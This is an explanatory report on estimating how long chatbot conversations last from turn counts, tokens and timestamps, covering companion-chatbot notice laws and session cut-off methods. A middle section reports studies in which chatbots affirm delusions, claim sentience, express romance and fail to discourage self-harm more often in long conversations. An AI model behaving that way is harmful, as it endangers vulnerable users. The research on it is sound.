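# Estimating how long a conversation has lasted from turn counts and context length

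## What turns, tokens and minutes each measure

Some people use a chat assistant for a minute and some for an afternoon, and many return to the same conversation days later. Whoever runs the service may want to know how long a person has been talking to it, perhaps to suggest a break or to catch an earlier answer that has gone out of date. A clock measures this directly, but often only the conversation itself is available. People then use the number of turns (roughly, exchanges between user and assistant) or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) as a proxy for elapsed time, taking a large count as a sign that a lot of time has passed.

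### What happens when a user presses send

The model carries nothing over from one message to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the basic interface as stateless, so the host (the app or program that runs the conversation) sends the entire history again with every request. In the guide's example, a first request containing only "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens, and the reply, "Hello!", to 6. When the user then asks for a description of language models, the host sends the greeting, the reply and the new question together, a total of 30 tokens, and the model generates 309 more. A third request would start with roughly 339 tokens of history, plus the user's new message.

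Anthropic (in a beta feature) and OpenAI both offer to keep the history on their own servers, so the host needs to send only the new message. The model still has to be given the earlier text, and OpenAI notes in its guide to conversation state that it bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input each time. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in Alibaba's cloud, where the serving system adds the inputs and outputs of previous turns to the front of each new request. The system can reuse stored intermediate results to avoid repeating the computation, but this doesn't shorten the text of the request.

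*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an active state, in which the model processes input and generates a reply, from a standby state, in which it waits without computing and so cannot track the passing time. The number of tokens in the next message is a poor guide to how long the user took, because a user may think for a long while before typing a short line, or paste a long passage in a moment. Token count is a better guide to generation time, since at a fixed speed a reply twice as long takes about twice as long to produce, but this covers only the model's side of the exchange.

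The same text can follow a pause of five seconds or five weeks. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this using conversations about dated appointments, such as a medical check-up, in which the user returned later to ask for help with planning. In the basic version, the prompt was identical to the byte whether the user came back one day before the appointment, 30 days after it or 120 days after it, so a model could tell these cases apart only by calling a clock tool. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) calls the default condition "temporal blindness". The host can reduce it by adding the time to the text, as that study did at the start of every message.

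Some hosts add a little information about time. An earlier wording of Anthropic's *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what the Claude apps supply at the start of every conversation. The newer wording mentions current models and products instead. A date at the top of a conversation doesn't give the time of day or record the pauses that follow.

The service itself is in a much better position to estimate duration. A sample record from the Alibaba logs contains the request's arrival time to the millisecond, its identifier, the identifier of the previous request in the same conversation, a user number, and the token counts (11,026 in, 312 out). Anyone with those records can follow the chain of identifiers and work out every pause. Benson (2026), in *Extracting Timestamps from ChatGPT IDs*, worked out by reverse engineering that the conversation identifiers in ChatGPT's web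 addresses have contained the time of creation since mid-2024. OpenAI does not document the format.

On OpenAI's community forum, rdarkb (2026), in *Expose Existing Message Timestamps to the Model and User*, pointed out that exported ChatGPT conversations include message times, but the model does not appear to receive them and so may describe work from the same morning as a few months old. In *Add Time Awareness to Long-Term Conversations*, cunicorn distinguished "order memory" from "time memory". Both were inferring from ChatGPT's behaviour, which is weaker evidence than documentation, but the OpenAI staff who replied did not dispute the description and passed the requests on. In services like these, then, the company usually has the message times even when the model does not receive them.

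### Turns, tokens and context length

A turn is one user message together with everything the system does before the next user message. If a coding assistant opens forty files and runs a test suite in response to a single instruction, that is all one turn. Usage varies, though. Anthropic's API reference uses the word for a single message from either side, with consecutive messages from the same side merged into one. A plain conversation of 12 user messages and 12 replies is 12 turns under the first definition and 24 under the second. A check set to fire at 20 turns would fire after 20 exchanges under the first and after 10 under the second, so it helps to settle the definition before estimating minutes.

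A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to about 75 English words, but notes that the ratio varies with the model, encoding and language. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran one set of standing instructions through the counters for two successive Claude models and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, an increase of 46 percent. For a 30-page PDF the increase was only 8 percent (from 56,482 to 60,934), so no single correction factor converts one model's counts into the other's. A token threshold tuned on the older model would be reached sooner on the newer one, even if users behaved the same way.

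Context length is the number of tokens the model is given at a particular moment, which includes more than the visible chat. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts towards the limit, a million tokens for its current models: the system prompt (the standing instructions), every message, tool results, images, documents, tool descriptions, and the output, including reasoning that the user may never read. Some of this is there before the user types anything. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of its coding tool Claude Code, the system prompt alone takes up 4,200 tokens.

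Unlike elapsed time, context length can go down. When a conversation nears the limit, the host may use compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary that takes fewer tokens. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages instead. Some Claude models keep their hidden reasoning from earlier turns in the context and others discard it, so two models can have different context lengths after an identical exchange.

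### Three meanings of "how long"

Minutes look like the simple part, but "how long has this person been talking to it?" has at least three sensible answers.

Turns, tokens and minutes can all be counted within a thread, which is one stored conversation that a user may leave and reopen at any time. OpenAI's stored conversation objects are exempt from the 30-day limit that applies by default to single saved responses, and a program can continue the same conversation across devices. Thread age is the wall-clock time (time as measured by an ordinary clock) since the first message, including all absences.

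Within a thread, a gap is the time between the start of one turn and the start of the next. A session is a run of turns with no gap longer than the inactivity cut-off the analyst picks, and session span is the wall-clock time from the first event of a session to the last. Sources also differ in how they use these terms. The Alibaba study uses "session" for what this report calls a thread, so session lengths from different sources may not be comparable.

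Active time is the part of a session in which the user is reading, typing, speaking or waiting for a reply. Time spent answering the door during a session counts toward its span but not its active time.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A user opens a thread at 9:00 on Monday and chats until 9:10, sending seven messages, with a three-minute phone call in the middle. At 15:00 on Tuesday, they paste in a 9,000-token document with a question about it, read the short answer and leave after a minute. On Friday, they return at 9:00 and send four more messages, finishing at 9:05. In this example, each question and its reply total 250 tokens, the token counts exclude the system prompt, and any absence of several hours ends a session.

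| | Monday | Tuesday | Friday | Whole thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Tokens added | 1,750 | 9,250 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Session span | 10 min | 1 min | 5 min | three sessions, 16 min in total |
| Active time | 7 min | 1 min | 5 min | 13 min |
| Thread age when the user stops | 10 min | 30 h 1 min | 96 h 5 min | 96 h 5 min |

At 9:05 on Friday, it is correct to say that the user has been talking for five minutes (the current session), 13 minutes (active time over the whole thread) or four days (thread age). A reminder to take a break should presumably be based on the current session. Thread age matters more if Monday's messages refer to something happening "tomorrow".

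The token count follows none of them. More than three quarters of the 12,000 tokens arrived during Tuesday's single minute. Context length barely grew on Monday, jumped on Tuesday, and grew very little on Friday, although Friday's visit was five times as long as Tuesday's. With a system prompt the size of Claude Code's, the total would be 16,200 tokens, with over a quarter of them present before the first message.

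Turns track active time better than tokens here, at about one per active minute on each of the three days. That is partly because of how the example was made. If the Tuesday document had been a contract that the user spent an hour reading alongside the assistant's summary, Tuesday's turn count would still have been one. Turns are as useless as tokens for estimating thread age. Two of the thread's eleven gaps, overnight into Tuesday and from Tuesday to Friday, account for all but about a quarter of an hour of its 96 hours, but each adds no more to the total of 12 turns than a gap of forty seconds does.

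To put realistic times on invented conversations, Cheng and colleagues calculated each ordinary gap between messages by adding the time for the model to generate its reply, for the user to read it, and for the user to write the next message, each in proportion to the length of the text. They also added about a second for each tool result and a little random variation. Nearly all of this time scales with the amount of text, so a token count could in principle recover some of it. They set the gap before the user's last message separately, making it small, medium or large for the subject under discussion, regardless of how much anyone had written. Real conversations contain both kinds of time, but only the first can be estimated from the text, and only roughly.

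### Why anyone uses the counts

Turns and tokens are used to estimate a conversation's duration, even though the server has a clock, because the person or program making the estimate often has no access to the server's records.

A model, or a simple rule applied to the same text, can count turns from the history the host sends, at least until compaction or trimming removes the early ones. Tokens are harder for the model to count. Of Anthropic's models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive a running count of the context they have used; the others have to estimate it from the length of the text. The host can read the count directly, since every response includes the number of tokens it used.

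Counting also needs no clock or time zone, and it can work on a single conversation without linking it to a person or to that person's other visits. This makes it attractive to developers who would rather not record when each user was awake and typing.

Researchers often work from old conversation logs that someone else collected and stripped down. ShareGPT, a widely used collection, has the content of each conversation and the order of its turns, but no request times or user identifiers, according to the comparison in the Alibaba study. Researchers who want to know whether those conversations lasted five minutes or two hours can only estimate from the turns and tokens.

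In each of these settings, someone has a count, such as 12 turns or 12,000 tokens, and wants to know what it implies about how many minutes the conversation lasted.

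## Deciding whether time or conversation length is what matters

Estimating how many minutes 12 turns took is worth doing only if the purpose depends on elapsed time, as it often does. A legal duty to remind a user every three hours depends on elapsed time, and so, roughly, does tiredness. Other concerns about long conversations involve the model, whose behaviour can change as the text it receives grows. For those, the turn count is already the relevant measure, and converting it into minutes would only add error.

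### Laws that run on a clock

Since 2025, US states have been passing laws on companion chatbots, roughly defined as chatbots that reply in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

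New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. At the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, according to *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. The duty applies to users of every age, according to a similar note from Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

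The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers fewer people because it requires recurring notices only for users the operator knows are minors. By default, the operator must show these users a notice "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions", reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

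On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which deletes the existing duties towards known minors, including the three-hour notice, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, default settings must instead limit a child to one hour in a single continuous session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* also explains that only a parent can change these settings. Most California bills take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, so the three-hour notice should end six months before the new limits begin.

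*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) quotes the final Oregon and Washington rules next to California's. Washington requires an hourly notice for minors, and Gluck suggests that some operators may show it to everyone rather than work out who is under 18. She also notes that California's and Washington's definitions may cover general-purpose assistants, so the rules could affect developers who don't think of their product as a companion.

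China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises Article 18 as calling for a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use, and lists this under the duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Providers must also cover usage duration in their safety assessments, so they need to measure time whether or not the reminder applies.

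| Rule | Who it covers | Time limit | Wording about continuity | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All users | Notice at the start, then every 3 hours | "continuing" interactions | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Notice every 3 hours | "continuing" interactions | January 2026 |
| China, Article 18 | Users with signs of dependence | Reminder every 2 hours | "consecutive" hours | July 2026 |
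| Oregon, SB 1546 | Known or likely minors | Notice every 3 hours | "three hours of interaction" | January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | All users | Notice at the start, then every 3 hours (hourly for minors) | "continued" or "continuous" interaction | January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Children, by default | At most 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day | "single continuous usage session" | July 2027 |

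Most of the remaining states follow one of these patterns. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* groups Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island with New York, which has three-hour reminders for everyone. Idaho and Nebraska have three-hour reminders for minors only, and Connecticut has the same intervals as Washington. Sources disagree about Georgia, where Gluck and Fryc list an hourly notice for minors, as does a bill text from the Georgia General Assembly. Gluck and Fryc also list the KIDS Act, a federal bill that has a three-hour interval and has passed one chamber of Congress.

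According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, legislators see these notices as a way to promote transparency, prevent deception and curb excessive engagement. Only excessive engagement is plainly about hours. A user's sense of talking to a person might depend more on how many intimate messages they have exchanged than on how long that took. Legislators nevertheless set the interval for the whole notice in hours, and operators have to follow it.

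### Where one interaction ends

A three-hour clock needs a rule for when to restart. Davis Polk's lawyers observed that New York's law does not specify how to tell when one interaction ends and another begins. Gluck found the same problem with the word "continuing" in California's law, since it is unclear how long a pause must be to reset the clock. Adam's Law defines "dark pattern" and "persistent conversational memory", but not a session.

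The Washington State Legislature came closer to addressing this. An earlier draft, *SHB 2225*, required a notice whenever the user began a new session, in addition to the notices at the start and every three hours. The later *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) omits that clause and does not define an interaction either.

Suppose a 16-year-old chats from 16:00 to 17:30, stops for dinner, and chats again from 18:15 to 20:00. If a 45-minute pause ends the interaction, neither stretch reaches three hours, so no three-hour notice is due. If the pause doesn't end it, the notice is due at 19:00. If only the time in use counts, which is one way to read Oregon's wording, the notice is due at 19:45. All three answers come from the same timestamps, so more precise records wouldn't settle which one is right.

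An operator can mostly avoid the problem because the laws set only a minimum frequency for notices. A host would seem to comply under any of these readings if it repeats the notice whenever a user returns from a pause and whenever three hours have passed since the last notice, though it still needs a clock to do this.

A second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a child, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that one ban concerns information about the child's health or personal life that the chatbot acquired in a previous session. An operator will therefore need to know when one session ends and the next begins to determine what the chatbot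 may draw on, as well as when to show a notice.

### Break reminders in products

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and offers the options "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company wrote that the reminders would appear during "long sessions" and presented them as a way to keep users in control of their time. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "very long sessions" and listed the reminders among the company's safeguards for people in distress.

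Neither announcement specifies what triggers the reminders. "A while" could refer to minutes, messages or a mix of the two. OpenAI also didn't explain how it separates one session from the next, or whether opening a new thread restarts the count. It wrote only that it would keep tuning when and how the reminders appear. Their stated purpose suggests that they depend on elapsed time. OpenAI could easily measure that from the message times on its servers, but an outsider can't tell from the announcements whether it does.

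If time matters more than length, which time to use depends on the purpose. For a break reminder, it is active time in the current session, possibly added up over several threads. For lost sleep, it is the user's local time, since twenty messages at three in the morning may be more of a concern than a hundred after lunch. Local time can't be determined from a message count or elapsed time alone.

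Sometimes the user's own words are better evidence than elapsed time or conversation length. The second OpenAI announcement gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells the model that they are invincible and can drive "24/7". That person may have sent only one message. OpenAI planned to have the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest, which it could do immediately.

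### When length itself is the risk

OpenAI also wrote in the same announcement that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens or after how many messages.

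The passing of time probably has little effect on a model's behavior, since the model usually receives the same text whether the user wrote it in one evening or over a month. If the same model behaves worse at message 200 than at message 2, the likely cause is the text it has received.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied long conversations that had gone badly. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. All 19 had shown signs of delusional thinking, and they or their relatives had reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 kinds of content, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient.

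They then used these labels to predict how many messages remained in the conversation after a given message, adjusting for that message's position. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

This is a correlation, and the researchers point out that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Their participants came forward because something had gone wrong, so the logs don't represent ordinary users. The study also measured length by the number of messages. The paper's discussion refers to excessive use and "extreme time spent engaging with chatbots", but the regression doesn't include hours. A conversation with twice as many messages may have taken twice as long, or the two sides may have been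 writing shorter messages more quickly.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) separated length from time in a follow-up study, *DelusionEval*. They took 677 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 of these users. Each stretch was a clear example of one of 16 chatbot behaviours, most of them harmful, such as endorsing a delusion, and a few protective, such as discouraging self-harm. Some stretches were used for more than one behaviour, so there were 589 different stretches in total.

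For each user message in a stretch, the researchers gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They left these new replies out of the transcript for later tests. A second model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed the behaviour. On earlier test messages, GPT-5.1's judgements had matched the majority view of human raters about 80 percent of the time.

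To test the effect of length, the researchers put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation in front of the stretch. The model received them all at once, so any change in its replies had to come from the added text, not from elapsed time.

The model was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts without the added history, and in 41.1 percent with 350 earlier messages added. If the two sides alternate, 350 messages is about 175 turns. The stretches in the main test average about 141 words per message, and at that rate the added history would be about 49,000 words, or roughly 66,000 tokens. That is far below the context limit of Anthropic's current models, so safeguards can weaken long before a conversation reaches its limit.

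A longer history from these logs is also likely to contain more bad replies, which the model could simply be imitating. The researchers therefore fitted a regression on both the number of added messages and the share of earlier chatbot messages that already showed the behaviour. With that share held constant, each 100 added messages raised the rate of relationship-affirming replies (such as declarations of love or friendship) by about 6 percentage points and the rate of delusional replies by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on actively helping with harm were indistinguishable from zero.

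The 30.0 and 41.1 percent figures come from different sets of cases. The researchers used the full set for the baseline, but at each length they kept only the cases with that many earlier messages available. The higher figure therefore comes only from conversations that had already run for at least 350 messages, which may have been harder cases to begin with. The self-harm test is also small, with 40 stretches from six people. Older models, mainly GPT-4o, wrote most of the chatbot's side of the history, so GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations that might never have developed with it.

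A developer can take this as support for watching conversation length, but it doesn't provide a threshold. The regression assumes that each additional message has the same effect, so it cannot show a point where behaviour suddenly gets worse. A trigger based on length would also miss many failures, because the model failed in 30 percent of cases with no added history. The choice of model made a larger difference than the history. In the main test, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0 percent of replies, and GPT-4o in 30.0 percent.

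It is also unclear whether the number of messages or tokens matters more, because the two grew together in these conversations. The researchers left out stretches that depended on uploaded files, so their results are a poor guide to a short conversation that contains a 60,000-token document.

### What resets each risk

A break helps a tired user but doesn't shorten the history the model receives. Someone who stops after 400 messages, sleeps, and returns to the same thread in the morning is rested, but the model still receives all 400 messages. Starting a new thread gives the model a short history, but the user is still tired.

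| Purpose | Quantity to watch | What resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour legal notice | Wall-clock time since the last notice | A new notice |
| Two-hour daily limit | Time in use that day, across all threads | The next day |
| Suggesting a break | Active time in the current session | A rest |
| Catching weaker safeguards | Messages or tokens the model receives | A new thread, possibly compaction |
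| Flagging an out-of-date answer | Wall-clock time since the answer | An updated answer |

Compaction may not reset a conversation, because the summary can carry over whatever was going wrong. Moore and colleagues did not test summaries or the memory features that some chatbots use to recall earlier threads, and they note that such features could materially change the results. With memory switched on, a new thread might not be a reset either.

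Adam's Law treats time and conversation length separately. Its one-hour and two-hour limits apply to how long a child spends on the service. Conversation length comes up in its conditions for letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations with users aged 16 or 17. By default, the operator may offer this memory only with controls against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures", and the law lists "limits on multiturn conversations" as one acceptable control. A service under this law could need a timer for the first rule and a message limit for the second.

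### Whether one trigger could serve both

A developer might object that the distinction matters little in practice, because people with very long threads have usually spent hours on them. A single message count could therefore prompt both a break reminder and a check on the model's safeguards. This objection has some merit. In the invented 12-turn thread, the user completed about one turn per active minute. At that pace, 350 messages take just under three hours, so one trigger would fire at about the right time for both the legal notice and the weaker safeguards. A false alarm also does little harm if it only shows a pop-up.

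This works only if the user does everything in one sitting and in one thread, at roughly that pace. The participants in Moore and colleagues' chat-log study averaged about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages each. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations accounts for most of the messages. If one of these users spent an evening on ten conversations of 14 messages, a trigger set at 100 messages per thread would never fire, even though the user's total was 140. Adding up messages across threads would give a better idea of how the user spent the evening, but would no longer measure how much text the model receives in any one thread.

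A thread can also become long through short sessions. At ten messages a day, it reaches 400 messages after 40 days, which is as much history as DelusionEval added, and the user may never have spent more than ten minutes on it at a time. That would be a good point to check the model's safeguards, but suggesting a break would be silly, and users who get used to dismissing pointless reminders may dismiss useful ones too.

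A shared trigger also causes a problem after it fires, because the thread stays above 350 messages permanently. A user who comes back the next morning could get a break reminder with their first message. The developer could prevent this by resetting the count to zero after each reminder, but the count would then stop tracking how much text the model receives. Keeping separate counts for reminders and safeguards would solve the problem, but the two would no longer share a trigger.

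The legal interval is even harder to estimate, because a turn count cannot establish whether three hours have passed. Someone who sends a message every 20 minutes completes nine turns in three hours. A trigger set at nine turns would catch that person, but it would go off every nine minutes for someone who sends a message every minute. The statutes leave open whether nine such scattered turns make up one "continuing" interaction, and an operator cannot settle that by counting turns.

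The objection is strongest when a user opens a new thread and types steadily in it for a whole evening. Turns and minutes then rise together, and a developer who has only a turn count might reasonably use it for both purposes. A developer can learn how common such evenings are, and how much the pace varies between users, only from conversations with timestamps.

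## Measuring duration from timestamps

Anyone with message timestamps can work out how long past conversations lasted, then check how well turn or token counts would have predicted those durations. The result depends partly on how they calculate duration from the timestamps, because a log records only when each message arrived, and what the user did between messages must be inferred.

### From a list of events to a session

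The analyst starts with a log that records each event's sender, thread, user and time to the second. They sort each user's events by time, calculate the gaps between consecutive events, and start a new session wherever a gap exceeds a chosen inactivity cut-off. A session's span is the time from its first event to its last, but calculating active time needs a further rule, because the user may have been away for part of the session.

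Suppose a log contains five messages, with gaps of 20 seconds, 50 seconds, 90 seconds and 40 minutes between consecutive messages. With a 30-minute cut-off, the long gap ends the first session, which has four messages and spans 2 minutes 40 seconds. The fifth message forms a second session with a span of zero, although somebody must have spent time writing or reading it. With a one-hour cut-off, all five messages belong to one session of 42 minutes 40 seconds, 16 times as long as the first session under the 30-minute cut-off.

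The log should also record when each reply finished. If it contains only the user's messages, a 40-minute gap could mean that the assistant was working or that the user was away. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding assistants' logs, tool calls such as test runs took an average of 23.5 minutes per session.

Session span and active time should be reported separately, and neither should be used as thread age. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138,231 conversations donated by 300 ChatGPT users and reports an average "conversation duration" of 16.6 hours for an average of six turns. Few people spend nearly three hours on a turn, so this figure almost certainly measures the time from the first message to the last, including every absence. The researchers treat it as part of the evidence that their data capture more continuous use than an older collection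 does, but two short visits a month apart would also produce a very long duration.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a month-long study of 22 people, reports elapsed time and active chat time separately, which avoids confusing the two. Elapsed time is the number of days from each person's first chat to their last, and active chat time excludes any inactivity of more than an hour.

Like the Alibaba study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses "session" to mean a whole conversation, no matter how often the user came back to it.

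### Where the 30-minute cut-off comes from

Many analysts treat a 30-minute gap between actions as the end of a session, a convention that goes back to a 1994 study of web browsing. Catledge and Pitkow (1995), in *Characterizing Browsing Strategies in the World-Wide Web*, recorded every action that 107 people at Georgia Tech took in an early browser over three weeks. People often left the browser running without touching it, so its opening and closing couldn't be used to mark sessions. The average time between actions was 9.3 minutes, and the researchers set the cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above that, at 25.5 minutes. Later researchers rounded this up to 30, according to Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*. The convention is therefore based on how people in one computing department browsed the early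 web, and there is no particular reason for it to suit a chatbot.

Halfaker and colleagues proposed finding the cut-off from the data instead. They plotted each user's gaps on a logarithmic scale, where the step from one minute to ten takes up as much room as that from ten to a hundred. In most of their logs, which included web searches, Wikipedia edits and film ratings, the gaps formed two humps, one around a minute (the next action in the same visit) and the other around a day (the next visit). They fitted bell curves to the humps and put the cut-off where a gap was equally likely to belong to either group.

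For ten of the twelve activities they tested, this gave a cut-off between 29 and 115 minutes, and they recommended an hour as a rule of thumb. The other two cut-offs were 14 minutes for matches of an online game and 335 minutes for questions posted on Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The Stack Overflow data had no clear valley between the humps, possibly because a good question takes so long to write. Chat users who write long, careful prompts might produce a similar pattern, so it is worth plotting the gaps, as the researchers advise, before adopting the one-hour rule. A plot can also expose bad data. In one log, the researchers found a spike at exactly 18 minutes and traced it to a few users who were probably automated programs.

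*What's in a Session* (2010) analyzed two months of web traffic from over a thousand students and found no natural boundary between sessions. The number and duration of sessions changed smoothly as the cut-off lengthened, without levelling off, so the paper calls the choice of cut-off purely arbitrary. Even if the distribution of gaps has a valley, it only marks the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest gaps under the fitted curves, and a particular 50-minute gap may still be misclassified.

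Recent studies have chosen cut-offs to suit their material. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used two hours for messages between people, after pilot tests in which cut-offs under one hour often split continuous exchanges and those over four hours merged separate ones. *Using Learning Analytics to Study Novice Learners' Work on Quantum Circuit Simulator* (2026) used 15 minutes for students submitting exercises and planned comparisons at 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

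A break reminder needs a minimum length for a pause to count as a rest, and that minimum can't be determined from a histogram of pause lengths. The laws that set three-hour intervals don't specify one either.

### How much the cut-off matters

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tested several cut-offs for dividing ChatGPT conversations into sessions. They used clickstream data (records of the web addresses a computer requests) from a panel of US desktop users between October 2024 and July 2025. They counted a conversation once for each month in which a household opened it, which gave 263,008 conversations. With a one-hour cut-off, so that a longer gap between loads of the same conversation marked a new session, they found 409,133 sessions.

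| Cut-off | Sessions | Change from one hour | Returns to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 449,391 | +9.8% | 186,383 |
| 30 minutes | 429,074 | +4.9% | 166,066 |
| 1 hour | 409,133 | – | 146,125 |
| 2 hours | 391,282 | −4.4% | 128,274 |

The last column subtracts 263,008 from the number of sessions because each conversation has one first session per month and any others are returns. Under the one-hour rule, about 36 percent of sessions were returns to a conversation that the household had already opened that month. Of the 186,383 gaps longer than 15 minutes, 69 percent were longer than two hours, so they start a new session under every cut-off in the table. Raising the cut-off from 15 minutes to two hours therefore reduces the number of sessions by only 13 percent.

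A thread's total turn count may therefore cover several visits. The average doesn't show how many threads people resumed, because a few favourite threads could account for most of the returns. Ruf and Detyniecki (2025), in *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers*, counted resumed threads in a month of logs from an organisation's internal chatbot. Of 40,065 threads, 5,073 (about 13 percent) had a pause of at least 30 minutes and 372 (under 1 percent) had one of more than 24 hours. A developer whose users resemble those office workers would have fewer resumed threads, though 13 percent is still enough to make many estimates wrong.

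The clickstream figures call for some caution because they record page loads, not messages. A whole ChatGPT conversation can take place without a page reload. If someone chats for two hours and then reloads, the data could show a two-hour gap and a "return" by a user who never left. Someone who opens an old thread to copy a recipe also adds a session without sending anything. Shi and colleagues had good coverage of message sends only for July 2025, so they couldn't correct for this across the ten months. They also ended every session at the end of the calendar month.

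Changing the cut-off can alter the total time substantially even when the number of sessions stays stable. Raising it past a three-hour gap removes only one session but adds three hours to the total. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reports total working time from a log of changes that coding agents made to a piece of software over 29 days. The total was 106 hours with a two-hour cut-off, 137 with three hours and 162 with four. The paper describes the result as insensitive to the exact threshold, but the highest total is over 50% higher than the lowest. Anyone estimating total time should therefore check how much the total itself changes with the cut-off.

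In other data, the choice of cut-off hardly affects the conclusions. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot that gave each user one permanent thread. A 30-minute cut-off divided the threads into 16,511 sessions, averaging just under seven minutes. The experiment compared a warmer chatbot personality with a more neutral one, and its main results held with cut-offs of 60 and 90 minutes. The same rule applied to both groups, so much of any error in the session lengths would cancel out in the comparison. A developer who needs to know whether one particular user has been chatting for an hour has no comparison group, so the error would remain.

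### Estimating active time

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab needed a measure of active time for a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, which 981 people completed. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, explain that voice conversations were easy to measure, because they could add up the lengths of the user's and the model's audio clips. Text has no equivalent, so they applied one rule to both:

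- If the next message comes within one minute, count the actual gap.
- Otherwise, count 15 seconds.

In the five-message example, the first two gaps total 70 seconds and count in full. The third and fourth messages count for 15 seconds each because the messages after them came 90 seconds and 40 minutes later, respectively. The last message also counts for 15 seconds because nothing follows it. The total is 115 seconds.

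Other rules give very different answers for the same messages. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) caps each gap at 30 minutes in its main estimate, so a night's sleep adds half an hour of "activity".

| Measure | Result for the five messages |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT rule | 1 min 55 s |
| Total session span, 30-minute cut-off | 2 min 40 s |
| Every gap, up to 30 minutes each | 32 min 40 s |
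| First message to last | 42 min 40 s |

Phang and colleagues checked their rule against the true length of the voice conversations. Its estimates were broadly right but tended to be too low. The researchers expected text to differ, because users are more likely to type a long question with several parts than to say it aloud, and the rule leaves out most of the time spent composing. If someone takes three minutes to type a question, the rule counts 15 seconds for the whole wait. They checked only voice conversations, so the size of the error for text is unknown.

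Phang and colleagues could have avoided the rule by counting messages, but they thought message counts would reflect the difference between text and voice even more strongly. A text user may put many questions into one message and get one long reply, while a voice user asks them one at a time and so has a much higher message count for the same amount of conversation. They mainly wanted to compare heavier users with lighter ones, and a rule that underestimates everyone's time by a similar proportion can still rank people roughly correctly. It is much less suitable for deciding when someone has reached 60 minutes.

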